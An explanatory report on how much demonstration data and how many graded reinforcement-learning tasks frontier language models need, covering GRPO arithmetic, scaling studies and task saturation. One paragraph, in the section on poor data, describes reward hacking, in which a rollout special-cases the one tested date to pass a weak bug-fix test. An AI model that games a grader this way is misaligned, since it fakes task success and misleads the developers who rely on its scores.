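# Data scarcity in the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of frontier AI models

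## What data do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning use?

A large language model is a neural network that developers first pre-train on trillions of words, mostly from the web, to predict each next piece of text. Later training turns this general predictor into a system that answers questions, repairs software or fills in a spreadsheet. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate examples of good answers or actions. In reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Both methods need material that the open web mostly lacks. For frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, the question is whether the supply of this material can grow as fast as the computing power that developers use to train on it.

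The full sequence has more than three steps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented model, describes pre-training, a "midtraining" stage, an extension to long documents, then SFT, preference tuning and RL. It also covers a variant in which RL starts directly from the base model, without SFT. So the order is a convention, but the stages differ sharply in what counts as one piece of data.

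### One bug fix in three stages

Suppose an open-source calendar library crashes whenever someone enters 29 February. A user reports the bug. A programmer finds the line that sets February to 28 days in every year, corrects it, and adds a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code.

Pre-training data is measured in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one. The bug report, the faulty code and the corrected code together make up perhaps a few thousand tokens among trillions, and nobody needs to label them. The public pages mostly leave out how the programmer got from the report to the fix, including which files they opened, which guesses failed and what the error messages looked like.

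SFT needs that middle part because it trains on demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with a response worked out in full. For software work the response is a trajectory, which Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, define as an agent's actions in order, interleaved with what the environment returned after each. For the calendar bug, the agent might open the date module, run the failing test, read the error, edit one line, run the tests again and submit. A person can write the demonstrations, but Ludwig and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, generated them with a larger language model, a practice known as distillation. They also left the tool outputs out of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, so that the smaller model learns which commands to issue rather than what the computer will print back.

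The size of a demonstration dataset can be measured in several ways. The training set in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) has 3,767 rows, taken from 1,590 trajectories that solve 489 different tasks. The number of tokens is no better a measure, since 83% of them are context (tool outputs and the model's earlier turns) and another 11% are the reasoning in the turns that the model learns from. Demonstrations can also be unsuccessful, because imitation does not itself check whether an example is good. Every trajectory in that dataset solved its task, but Ludwig and colleagues kept unsuccessful ones in their smaller dataset because it had so few examples.

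RL uses tasks, each consisting of an instruction and a way of judging whether the model carried it out. The model attempts the task inside an environment, the software that determines which actions are possible and what they do. Barber and Denain, who interviewed people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give the repair of a code repository as their first example. For the calendar library, the environment is a container (a sealed package of software that runs the same way anywhere) holding the code as it stood just before the fix. The user's report is the instruction. The grader runs the programmer's new test to check that the fault is gone, and the older tests to check that nothing else broke. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents 2,438 tasks of this form, drawn from real Python projects,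 and describes the result as the first training environment for software engineering agents.

Ludwig and colleagues used the programmer's own correction to check the task, not as an example for the model to imitate. They ran these reference fixes to confirm that their containers worked, and deleted all later history from each repository so that the model could not look up the answer.

SFT and RL require a developer to collect different data, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, shows. In SFT, both the question and the answer come from a dataset, while in RL only the question does, and the model in its current state generates as many answers as the developer will pay to compute. A single task can therefore yield thousands of attempts, but only if it comes with a working environment and a grader, which are much rarer than the tasks themselves. Ludwig and colleagues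 gathered over 180,000 bug-fix tasks from more than 3,500 repositories, and only 13,500 of them came with a ready container. The rest could still provide demonstrations of a sort, from a teacher that read and edited code without running it, but they could not provide a test result.

### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

*DeepSeekMath* introduced a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which shows plainly how scores turn into learning. The model makes several complete attempts, or rollouts, at the same task. The grader gives each a reward, and each rollout then receives an advantage:

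advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Say the model makes four attempts at the calendar bug and only the first passes the tests. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58. Training then makes the first rollout more likely and the other three less likely. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The sample version, which divides by three instead of four, gives +1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention.) In the basic method, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so if a successful attempt opened six irrelevant files, training reinforces those steps too. *DeepSeekMath* also tried scoring each step separately, which needs a second model to judge them.

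If all four attempts fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the task, although the developer has paid for four rollouts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with pass-or-fail rewards the update contrasts the successful rollouts with the failed ones, and its strength is the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k)) / G for k successes among G attempts. With four attempts, the strength is 0.43 for one success, 0.5 for two, and zero for none or four.

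The probability that all G rollouts in a group succeed or all fail is p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the pass rate, the share of the model's rollouts that succeed. If a model fixes the calendar bug a quarter of the time, this happens in about 32% of groups of four. Bay and Yearick calculate that it would happen in 44% of groups of eight on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded solve rates.

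A task is thus useful data only for a particular model at a particular point in its training. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open RL system, found that the number of prompts the model always answered correctly kept rising during training, leaving fewer it could learn from. The system therefore samples extra prompts and discards those on which the model's attempts all succeed or all fail. Pre-training text does not lose its value in this way. Frontier developers do not publish most of their algorithms, and some published variants omit the division by the standard deviation, but any method that compares attempts with their group's average gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt scores the same.

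### Five kinds of data

Demonstrations and graded tasks are the two forms that training consumes most directly. Three others feed into them or work beside them.

| Kind of data | One unit | For the calendar bug |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A request and a good response, worked out in full | The bug report, then every command and edit up to a working fix |
| Preference judgement | Several responses to one request, and a verdict on which is better | Two fixes that both pass the tests, and a reviewer's choice of the cleaner one |
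| Graded task | An instruction, an environment and a grader | The report, the old code in a container, and the tests |
| Expert work trace | A step-by-step record of a professional at work | A log of the programmer's hour on the bug, wrong turns included |
| Interaction data | A record of someone using an AI product | A developer rejects an assistant's fix and rewrites two lines of it |

Preference judgements matter most for tasks where no test can check the answer. According to *DeepSeekMath*, developers typically use these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses during RL. Direct preference optimisation instead trains the model directly on the preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

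Traces and interaction data are closer to ordinary work, but they are incomplete as training data. The data vendor Scale AI's catalogue, *Off-the-Shelf Frontier Data*, offers step-by-step recordings of professionals using desktop software, as well as coding tasks with automatic checks. Each recording shows what one person did but has no grader attached. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) proposes using real code repositories as a source of feedback. When maintainers reject a change submitted by an AI agent, the rejection provides a negative signal based on human judgement. It comes with context, but if the maintainers don't explain their decision, the reason remains unclear.

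Vendors and developers can also convert one kind of data into another. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, vendors spend heavily on companies' private code repositories because the old bugs and their fixes can become RL tasks. Conversely, Barber and Denain describe developers saving successful RL rollouts and training on them as demonstrations. The same bug fixes may appear in several datasets under different names, in which case adding up the datasets would overstate the amount of independent material.

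### From counting text to making tasks

Concern about running out of data began with text. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022) projected that developers would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026 and low-quality data between 2030 and 2050. A revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2024), estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. Its median projection was that models would use all of this text by 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032.

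Villalobos and colleagues compared the stock of text on the indexed web with the growth of training datasets, about 2.4-fold a year. They estimated the stock from the number of pages in Google's index and the average amount of text on a page, then adjusted for poor quality and repeated use. Two research findings had pushed back the projected date when the text would run out since 2022. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which added another factor of two to five. Both findings let developers make better use of existing text, and similar advances could delay any forecast shortage. A shortage could also come sooner than forecast. If developers found it profitable to train comparatively small models on up to a hundred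 times more text than usual, the stock would have run out by 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues thought progress could continue even after developers had used all the text. Training larger models on the same text could bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more computing power before levelling off. The researchers expected synthetic data, other media or more efficient learning to help after that.

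By then attention was already moving to later training. Barber and Denain date the change from OpenAI's o1, a model that learned by RL on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts at SemiAnalysis, attributed the major capability gains of the preceding months to greater computing power for RL, while noting that pre-training was still improving. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that more than half of Scale AI's training work involved RL, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier, according to the company's head of product for RL environments. These figures come from one vendor, and they fit equally well with Kantrowitz's interpretation, that traditional training has hit some limits, and with a simpler one, that RL had begun to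 produce good results.

The supply of RL tasks is hard to forecast in the same way. Villalobos and colleagues could estimate a stock because the pages already existed, but most RL tasks do not exist until someone makes them. The industry also has no agreed unit for counting them. Barber and Denain found that some people use "environment" for one container with one task, while others use it for a whole collection.

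### The Epoch AI interviews

Much of what outsiders know about how tasks are made therefore comes from people who make or buy them, and Barber and Denain's study is the source that others rely on most. Barber, a guest author, and Denain, who works at Epoch AI, gathered answers from 18 people at start-ups that build RL environments, at frontier developers and at "neolabs", a loose term for newer AI companies such as the coding-tool maker Cursor. Nine people answered on calls and the other nine in writing. Four more people checked the findings without adding to them.

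The post identifies interviewees only by role, such as "one RL environment founder" or "one neolab researcher". It doesn't say how many people in each role were interviewed, so readers cannot tell whether several quotations from founders come from different people. The post appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI describes as opinionated and informal, and it expresses its authors' views, not the organisation's.

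Many of the interviewees sell the products they were asked about. A founder benefits if AI developers believe two claims that appear in the post, that environments are the bottleneck and that cheap tasks waste expensive computing time. The answers are therefore best weighed individually. Some don't help the speaker and may even go against their interest. For example, one founder admitted that it would be hard to say how much customers used the product for RL and how much for demonstrations. Buyers support other answers, such as the usual price range for a task, which a neolab researcher confirmed. The interviews are good evidence that a problem exists and that practitioners take it seriously, but weak evidence of how common it is. The post also predicted that the picture would look quite different within a year.

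### Four ways in which data can limit progress

"Data shortage" covers at least four situations: the data does not exist, costs too much, is too low in quality to learn from, or is too narrow for what the model learns to transfer to other tasks.

Training data is missing when nobody recorded the work or nobody knows how to grade it. Software is unusual in having plenty of both records and grading methods, because programmers routinely keep the history of their code and write tests. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI to start a business selling training data, argues that most economically important skills barely appear in existing datasets. He adds, in remarks reported in The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, that a recording of an expert's good solution doesn't show whether a different approach would have worked. Ho has a commercial interest in these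 claims, but his second point holds because RL has to score approaches the expert never took.

Cost is the obstacle when someone could make the data but the improvement would not be worth the expense. The bug-fix tasks without containers are a fair example. Engineers could presumably get many of those old repositories to run with enough labour, but Ludwig and colleagues note that researchers usually discard them. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted between $200 and $2,000 for each new task.

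Poor data can be plentiful and cheap. If the test for the calendar bug checks only 29 February 2024, a rollout that adds a special case for that date receives the full reward, and training reinforces this behavior, which developers call reward hacking. Conversely, a test that requires one particular error message fails correct fixes that use different wording. Environments can also be defective. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many of the website copies in circulation are too buggy to be useful.

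The evidence is mixed on whether narrow data teaches a model anything beyond its own kind of task. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* reports gains on coding benchmarks whose set-up and submission format differed from those in training. Ludwig and colleagues fine-tuned an agent only on Python trajectories, and it resolved 44.1% of the issues in a benchmark of other programming languages. Both results concern transfer between similar kinds of programming. Practitioners are more doubtful about transfer to less similar tasks. A founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities, and Scale AI's product head sees some generalisation with "fundamental limitations".

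All four problems can make a model stop improving, but they need different remedies. A bigger budget deals with cost, but it deals with missing data only where someone can work out how to grade the result. It does little for a weak grader if it buys more tasks with the same fault, and more tasks of the same narrow kind will not widen what the model can do. Telling the problems apart requires checking whether the rollouts still differ in their scores, whether a stricter grader agrees with the original one, and whether any gain appears on work that was not in the training set.

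## How much demonstration data does supervised fine-tuning need?

Published answers range from under a thousand examples to more than a million. They differ partly because an example can be a paragraph of advice, a worked mathematics problem or a hundred steps at a command line. The rest of the difference depends largely on how much of the skill the model had before fine-tuning.

### Results from about a thousand examples

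The low estimates go back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), which fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Of these, 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the other 250 themselves. Crowd workers compared the model's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated its answer as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer its answers to those of a model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Increasing the data from one source up to sixteenfold did not measurably improve a smaller LLaMA model.

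Those tests measured how much readers liked an answer. Two papers from early 2025 reported similar results for mathematics, where answers are right or wrong. Both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, and tested the fine-tuned version on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini models write out its reasoning and answer for each. They discarded questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 fields, favouring long reasoning. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% when the software stopped the model from finishing early by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning. Ye, Huang and colleagues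 (2025), in *LIMO*, used 817 problems and went from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME, and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. (The starting scores differ, probably because one team took a single answer per problem and the other averaged 16.)

Both small training sets were drawn from much larger pools. Muennighoff and colleagues generated all 59,000 traces before selecting 1,000, and Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems. Selection seems to matter, since a model trained on 1,000 random examples from the *s1* pool scored only 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 50% for the selected 1,000. But the test has only 30 problems, so the gap is four problems. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, one problem better than the selected 1,000.

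### What a small set can draw out

Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later tuning teaches it which format to use when interacting with people. Muennighoff and colleagues similarly suggested that pre-training had already exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates it".

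The best evidence for this comes from Ye and colleagues, who trained an older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and size as the newer model, but its pre-training data was weaker, particularly in mathematics and code. It scored 10.0% on AIME, compared with 57.1% for the newer model. This is only one pair of models, and they may differ in other ways, but the result fits the hypothesis. If a model learned little about a task in pre-training, a small set of demonstrations has little to draw out, and the developer needs many more demonstrations or more pre-training data. This is likely the case for computer use, since the public web has few records of the steps involved.

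There is also evidence that fine-tuning teaches more than format. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters on the 1,000 LIMA examples with training it on 1,000 examples of one specific task. The task-specific examples led to far better results on school mathematics and on questions that require several steps of lookup. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also concludes that reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work on style suggested. Zhou and colleagues themselves found that adding 30 conversations raised the share of excellent replies in dialogue from 45.2% to 76.1%. If each skill needs its own examples, a thousand may be enough for one skill, but the total grows with the number of skills a developer wants.

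### Where more examples keep helping

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments on reasoning data and fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on up to 1.2 million examples. Scores on most benchmarks were still improving at a million examples. Scores on MATH500 and another mathematics test were levelling off near the maximum, and scores on a set of very hard expert questions did not improve with more data. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.0% to 54.3% with 100,000 examples and to 69.0% with 1.2 million, so most of the gain came from the first 100,000.

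This looks inconsistent with *s1*, where 58,000 extra examples added one correct answer. But the selection process had rejected most of those examples as too easy or badly formatted, or had passed them over for questions with longer reasoning. The test was also too small to rule out a gain of more than three points with each doubling, since the 95% interval for the difference between the full set and the selection runs from −13 to +20 points. *s1* also reports that a model of the same size, fine-tuned by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6%, and leaves open whether 1,000 examples could match it.

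For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the newer studies mostly find steady gains. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the share of software issues that the model resolved rose from 6.2% with no fine-tuning to 57.8% with 60,000 multi-turn samples. The curve was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the data added about the same amount. *SWE-Master* also reports a plateau beyond 48,000 samples, but going from 48,000 to 60,000 is only a third of a doubling, so a curve that was still logarithmic would also look nearly flat there. *daVinci-Env* (2026) found that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, rose approximately log-linearly with training steps for two model sizes and two kinds of agent software.

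*Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) reports results for three dataset sizes on Terminal-Bench 1.0, which tests work at a command line. The score was 28 with 8,000 traces, 32 with 32,000 and 35 with 50,000. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) used smaller datasets, of 500 to 2,000 examples, and measured how well a coding model predicted the text of good traces.

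| Study | Training examples | Result | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | 100,000 to 1.2 million | AIME 2024: 54.3% to 69.0% | +4.1 points |
| Guha and colleagues | 100,000 to 1.2 million | MATH500: 89.0% to 90.0% | +0.3 points |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 1,000 to 59,000 | AIME 2024: 50.0% to 53.3% | +0.6 points |
| *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* | 8,000 to 50,000 | Terminal-Bench 1.0: 28 to 35 | +2.6 points |
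| *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* | 500 to 1,000 | Prediction loss | about 12.7% lower |
| *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* | 1,000 to 2,000 | Prediction loss | 6.5% to 9.1% lower |

The point gains in the last column are averages, calculated by dividing the total improvement by the number of doublings. Even if the gain per doubling is constant, each point takes more traces than the last. At 2.6 points per doubling, a model trained on 50,000 traces would need another 50,000 to gain the next 2.6 points. The loss figures are harder to interpret because a model that predicts text better does not necessarily do better work. Zhou and colleagues found that answers improved while prediction on unseen text got worse.

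Small demonstration sets can also help agents. *SETA* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,112 successful traces improved its Terminal-Bench score, although the measure is lenient because it counts a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.

These experiments used models of at most 72 billion parameters, and in most of them a stronger model generated the examples. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy from. The curves are therefore better evidence of how quickly a weaker model can catch up than of how much a frontier model would gain from the same number of demonstrations. Guha and colleagues leave open what happens as the student approaches its teacher's level.

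### Choosing between SFT and RL

RL can train a model to fix a bug without any demonstration if the model sometimes succeeds and the tests are sound. If the model never fixes the bug, RL teaches it nothing, but SFT can still train it to imitate a single good trace. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that SFT is the practical choice when good traces are fairly easy to produce but it is hard to get a reliable grader or enough variation between attempts. The same person had seen the use of SFT grow, especially for training models to alternate between thinking and using tools.

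A start-up founder told Barber and Denain that developers who trail the frontier tend to be more interested in SFT than in RL, because large RL systems are hard to build and it is "easy to throw stuff into your SFT mix". This is one seller's impression, but it fits the open research, where SFT has often been the quicker route. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that all started from Qwen3-32B. The starting model averaged 22.8% on seven benchmarks, two models trained with RL averaged about 27%, and four trained with SFT averaged between 28% and 45%. These results are weak evidence about which method is better in principle, since the RL models had only about 4,500 tasks each and the SFT models had up to 264,000 examples.

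Developers can also combine SFT and RL. Raoof and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model given SFT and then RL did better on average than their best model of that size trained with only one of the two. RL can also produce demonstrations. Barber and Denain report that developers save successful RL rollouts and use them in mid-training, though one interviewee doubted that this was driving purchases of environments yet. Saved rollouts help only with tasks that already have a grader and that the model can sometimes complete.

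### Why hours of expert work are hard to demonstrate

The LIMA examples average about 750 tokens each. *SWE-Prime* (2026) trains coding agents on traces of up to 131,072 tokens, and the longest would hold as much text as about 175 LIMA examples. An expert can write and check a short answer in one sitting, but a trace of several hours' work poses other problems.

People rarely write down their reasoning. An accountant who reconciles a set of books leaves behind a corrected spreadsheet and perhaps a log of clicks, but not why one entry looked suspicious. Ye and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions in mathematics. They trained models on solutions to 500 problems at five levels of quality, from bare lists of steps to full explanations that included checks of the work. Models trained on the barest solutions scored about 15 points lower on AIME than those trained on the fullest. The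 loss may be different for office work, but any method of recording that work also has to deal with missing reasoning.

Longer traces are also more likely to contain mistakes. If an expert gets each step right 99% of the time, a 20-step trace is free of mistakes in 82% of cases and a 100-step trace in only 37%. (This treats the steps as independent and ignores that people notice and repair mistakes.) An early mistake does more damage than a late one. If the accountant opens last year's ledger at the start, every later step may be competent and still lead to the wrong result, and cutting off the end of the trace won't fix it. A reviewer has to follow the whole record to find such a mistake.

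Traces are still hard to obtain when a model produces them. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), a strong model attempted each of roughly 3,000 scientific tasks three times and succeeded at least once on 838 (27.9%). The roughly 9,000 attempts yielded 1,422 verified traces. The other 72% of tasks yielded none, so traces are scarcest for the hardest tasks. *MiroThinker* (2025) found that even leading models' traces often contained repeated passages and tool calls that used the wrong name, which its developers had to filter out or repair.

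Longer traces seem to make better training data. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) compared a model trained on 1,000 traces of at most 20 turns with one trained on 1,000 traces of 41 to 60 turns. On one benchmark, the model trained on longer traces made more tool calls per task (42.0 versus 17.7) and more productive ones (24.0 versus 11.7). Raoof and colleagues also got better training sets by keeping the traces with more turns. However, longer traces contain more tokens, so some of the benefit may come from having more data.

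### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Quality" in these studies depends less on correct answers than one might expect. Only 53.6% of the answers in the *s1* set of 1,000 were correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers, and none clearly beat keeping them all. In *Terminal-World* (2026), agents got worse when training left out failed traces, and worse still when it penalised them. A failed attempt may still contain many sensible steps. *SWE-Prime* filters within traces, training only on selected segments of successful ones.

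How much selection matters also depends on the amount of data. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* found that going from 500 to 1,000 traces reduced the loss about 18 times as much as choosing the best-rated traces did. At 2,000 traces, selection helped more, reducing the loss by 3.6% compared with a random choice.

The choice of tasks has a much larger effect. Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of tasks at 10,000 traces each, and scores on a sample of 100 software issues varied by about 30 points. Training on a set of artificial bugs gave the highest score on those issues, 32%, but only 6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Training on questions from a computer-help forum gave 13% and 11%, respectively. An agent trained on a mix of the four best sources performed more evenly across benchmarks than one trained on the best source alone. For reasoning problems,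 however, Guha and colleagues had found that training on two sources of coding questions beat training on sixteen by 5 points. A plausible explanation is that exam-style problems require much the same skill whatever their source, while repairing code and administering a server require different skills.

Broad coverage matters more as the dataset grows. In their largest runs, Raoof and colleagues saw diminishing returns from repeating their top few sources, so they added new ones. Their final 100,000 examples averaged 44.8% on the seven benchmarks, against 40.9% for another set of 264,000. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* found that scores fell when whole domains were removed but the number of traces stayed at about 9,000. Repetition also has limits. In *Youtu-LLM* (2025), showing a model the same mathematical traces up to three times as often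 kept helping, but at five times as often, two of the measured skills declined.

*Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (2026) puts quantity and coverage into one formula. Its simplest version predicts performance from the number of traces, N, alone:

performance = U × σ(b₀ + b₁ log₂ N)^ν

σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, U is the ceiling, and the experiment determines the other constants. Each doubling of N adds the same amount inside the brackets, but the performance gain shrinks as performance nears U. The better version of the formula lets U depend on the make-up of the data. Its average error was 0.029, against 0.171 for the version that only counts traces, when the researchers tested both on the held-out quarter of runs with the most computing power. The ceiling rose with the number of apps in the training environments and with the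 number and complexity of the data profiles used for each task. The environments were synthetic, so the exact numbers may not carry over to real offices. If the pattern does, a developer who keeps collecting traces from the same few apps will approach a limit that only new apps and more varied data can raise.

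## How many tasks does a growing reinforcement learning run need?

A developer can use far more computing power on an RL task than on a demonstration, because the model makes new attempts each time it trains on the task. But the model learns less from the task as it gets better at it, and eventually the developer has to replace it. The number of tasks a run needs depends on how long each one stays useful and how much computing power each attempt takes.

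### Why a task wears out

Since GRPO learns only from groups with mixed results, what matters is how often they occur. At pass rate p, the chance for a group of G rollouts is

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With 64 rollouts per group, a task that the model solves 2% of the time gives a mixed result in about 73% of groups. At a pass rate of 0.1%, only 6% of groups are mixed, so the developer would need about 1,000 rollouts to get one group the model can learn from. The same is true of a task that the model fails only 0.1% of the time.

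| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 47% |

The minimum pass rates that practitioners want match this arithmetic. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. A founder also advised against tasks that the model never solves because they may be impossible. This concern doesn't apply if another annotator has solved the task without seeing the answer. One interviewee suggested mixing tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable as training proceeds.

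According to Barber and Denain, a developer might discard a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. The formula does not explain this upper limit, because a group of 64 rollouts at that rate is almost certain to include both successes and failures. The contrast between them is also nearly as strong as at 50%, and much stronger than at 2%. The limit probably exists because a task at 70% has at most 30 percentage points left to gain, and the same rollouts could go to a harder task.

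Tasks keep crossing the upper limit during a run. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers periodically searched the remaining problems for newly saturated ones and had found 443 more by the 80th training step. They kept these problems and constructed failed rollouts to contrast with the model's correct answers. Accuracy on the 2025 AIME rose from 22% to 33% over those 80 steps, in what the researchers call a preliminary test. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) proposes starting the model partway through one of its rare failed attempts. For the calendar bug, that would mean giving the agent a repository in which it has already edited the wrong file. The model then fails more often and has to learn to recover. Both methods keep a task useful for longer, but they can only make the model more reliable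 at something it already does well.

### What happens when the set of tasks stays fixed

The largest published experiment on RL scaling kept its tasks fixed and added computing power. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had held back from the same collection. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

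R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing power used so far, R₀ the pass rate at the start and A the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, with C_mid at 10,909 GPU-hours and B at 1.70. With those values, the model made about 93% of its total gain in the first 50,000 GPU-hours and about 98% by 100,000.

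In the same experiments, the ceiling also depended on the model and the training method, so a plateau does not necessarily mean that the model has learned all it can from the problems. A larger model, Llama-4 Scout, had a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. In an early version of the method, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Khatri and colleagues also raised the ceiling by managing the tasks, first by ignoring groups with identical scores and then by permanently removing any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time. But they never varied the number of problems, and their formula holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data.

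It is less clear whether a run reaches a ceiling within a realistic budget. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both the S-curve and a log-linear curve, which has no ceiling, to the first 200 steps, and the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. When they extended training to 350 steps, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear curve, while the mixed run levelled off. It is odd that the run with more varied tasks levelled off first, but this may be chance, since there was only one run of each kind. Both runs made fewer than four passes through their problems. Cheng and colleagues also note that Meta reported log-linear gains with more RL steps for its Muse Spark model in 2026. But those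 gains were in scores on the training tasks, which can keep rising after performance on new tasks has stopped improving.

### How often can a developer reuse a task?

A developer needs fewer tasks if a run can reuse each one many times. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by fixing the total amount of training and varying the number of unique mathematics problems. Performance did not drop significantly when they used a twenty-fifth as many problems, 25 times each. At 100 uses per problem, the model overfitted, becoming tuned to the training problems at the expense of new ones. The researchers concluded that the total amount of training matters more than the number of unique problems.

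Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different answer in *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, although reuse was not their main subject. They compared training on a full set of problems with training on a fifth of it, using the same total number of rollouts, so each problem in the smaller set got about five times as many. They averaged the results over MATH500, two years of AIME, a science test and a coding test.

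| Starting model | Before RL | Random fifth | Selected fifth | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.8 | 56.3 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3 | 52.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 21.7 | 29.4 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Training on a random fifth of the problems gave between 39% and 49% of the gain from the full set, a large loss at a level of reuse that Tan and colleagues found harmless. Differences in the tests may explain some of this gap. Tan and colleagues tested on held-out problems from the same collection as the training set, and gave every subset the same spread of difficulty. A small sample may be enough to improve a model on similar problems, but still leave weaknesses that show up on contest papers or science questions.

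The selected fifth recovered about 96% of the gain. Tang and colleagues first looked for problems that represented the collection but differed from each other, then had the model attempt them and favoured those of middling difficulty. As with the small sets of demonstrations for SFT, someone has to make the whole collection before anyone can select from it. A developer would save on production only if it knew in advance which tasks the model would learn from.

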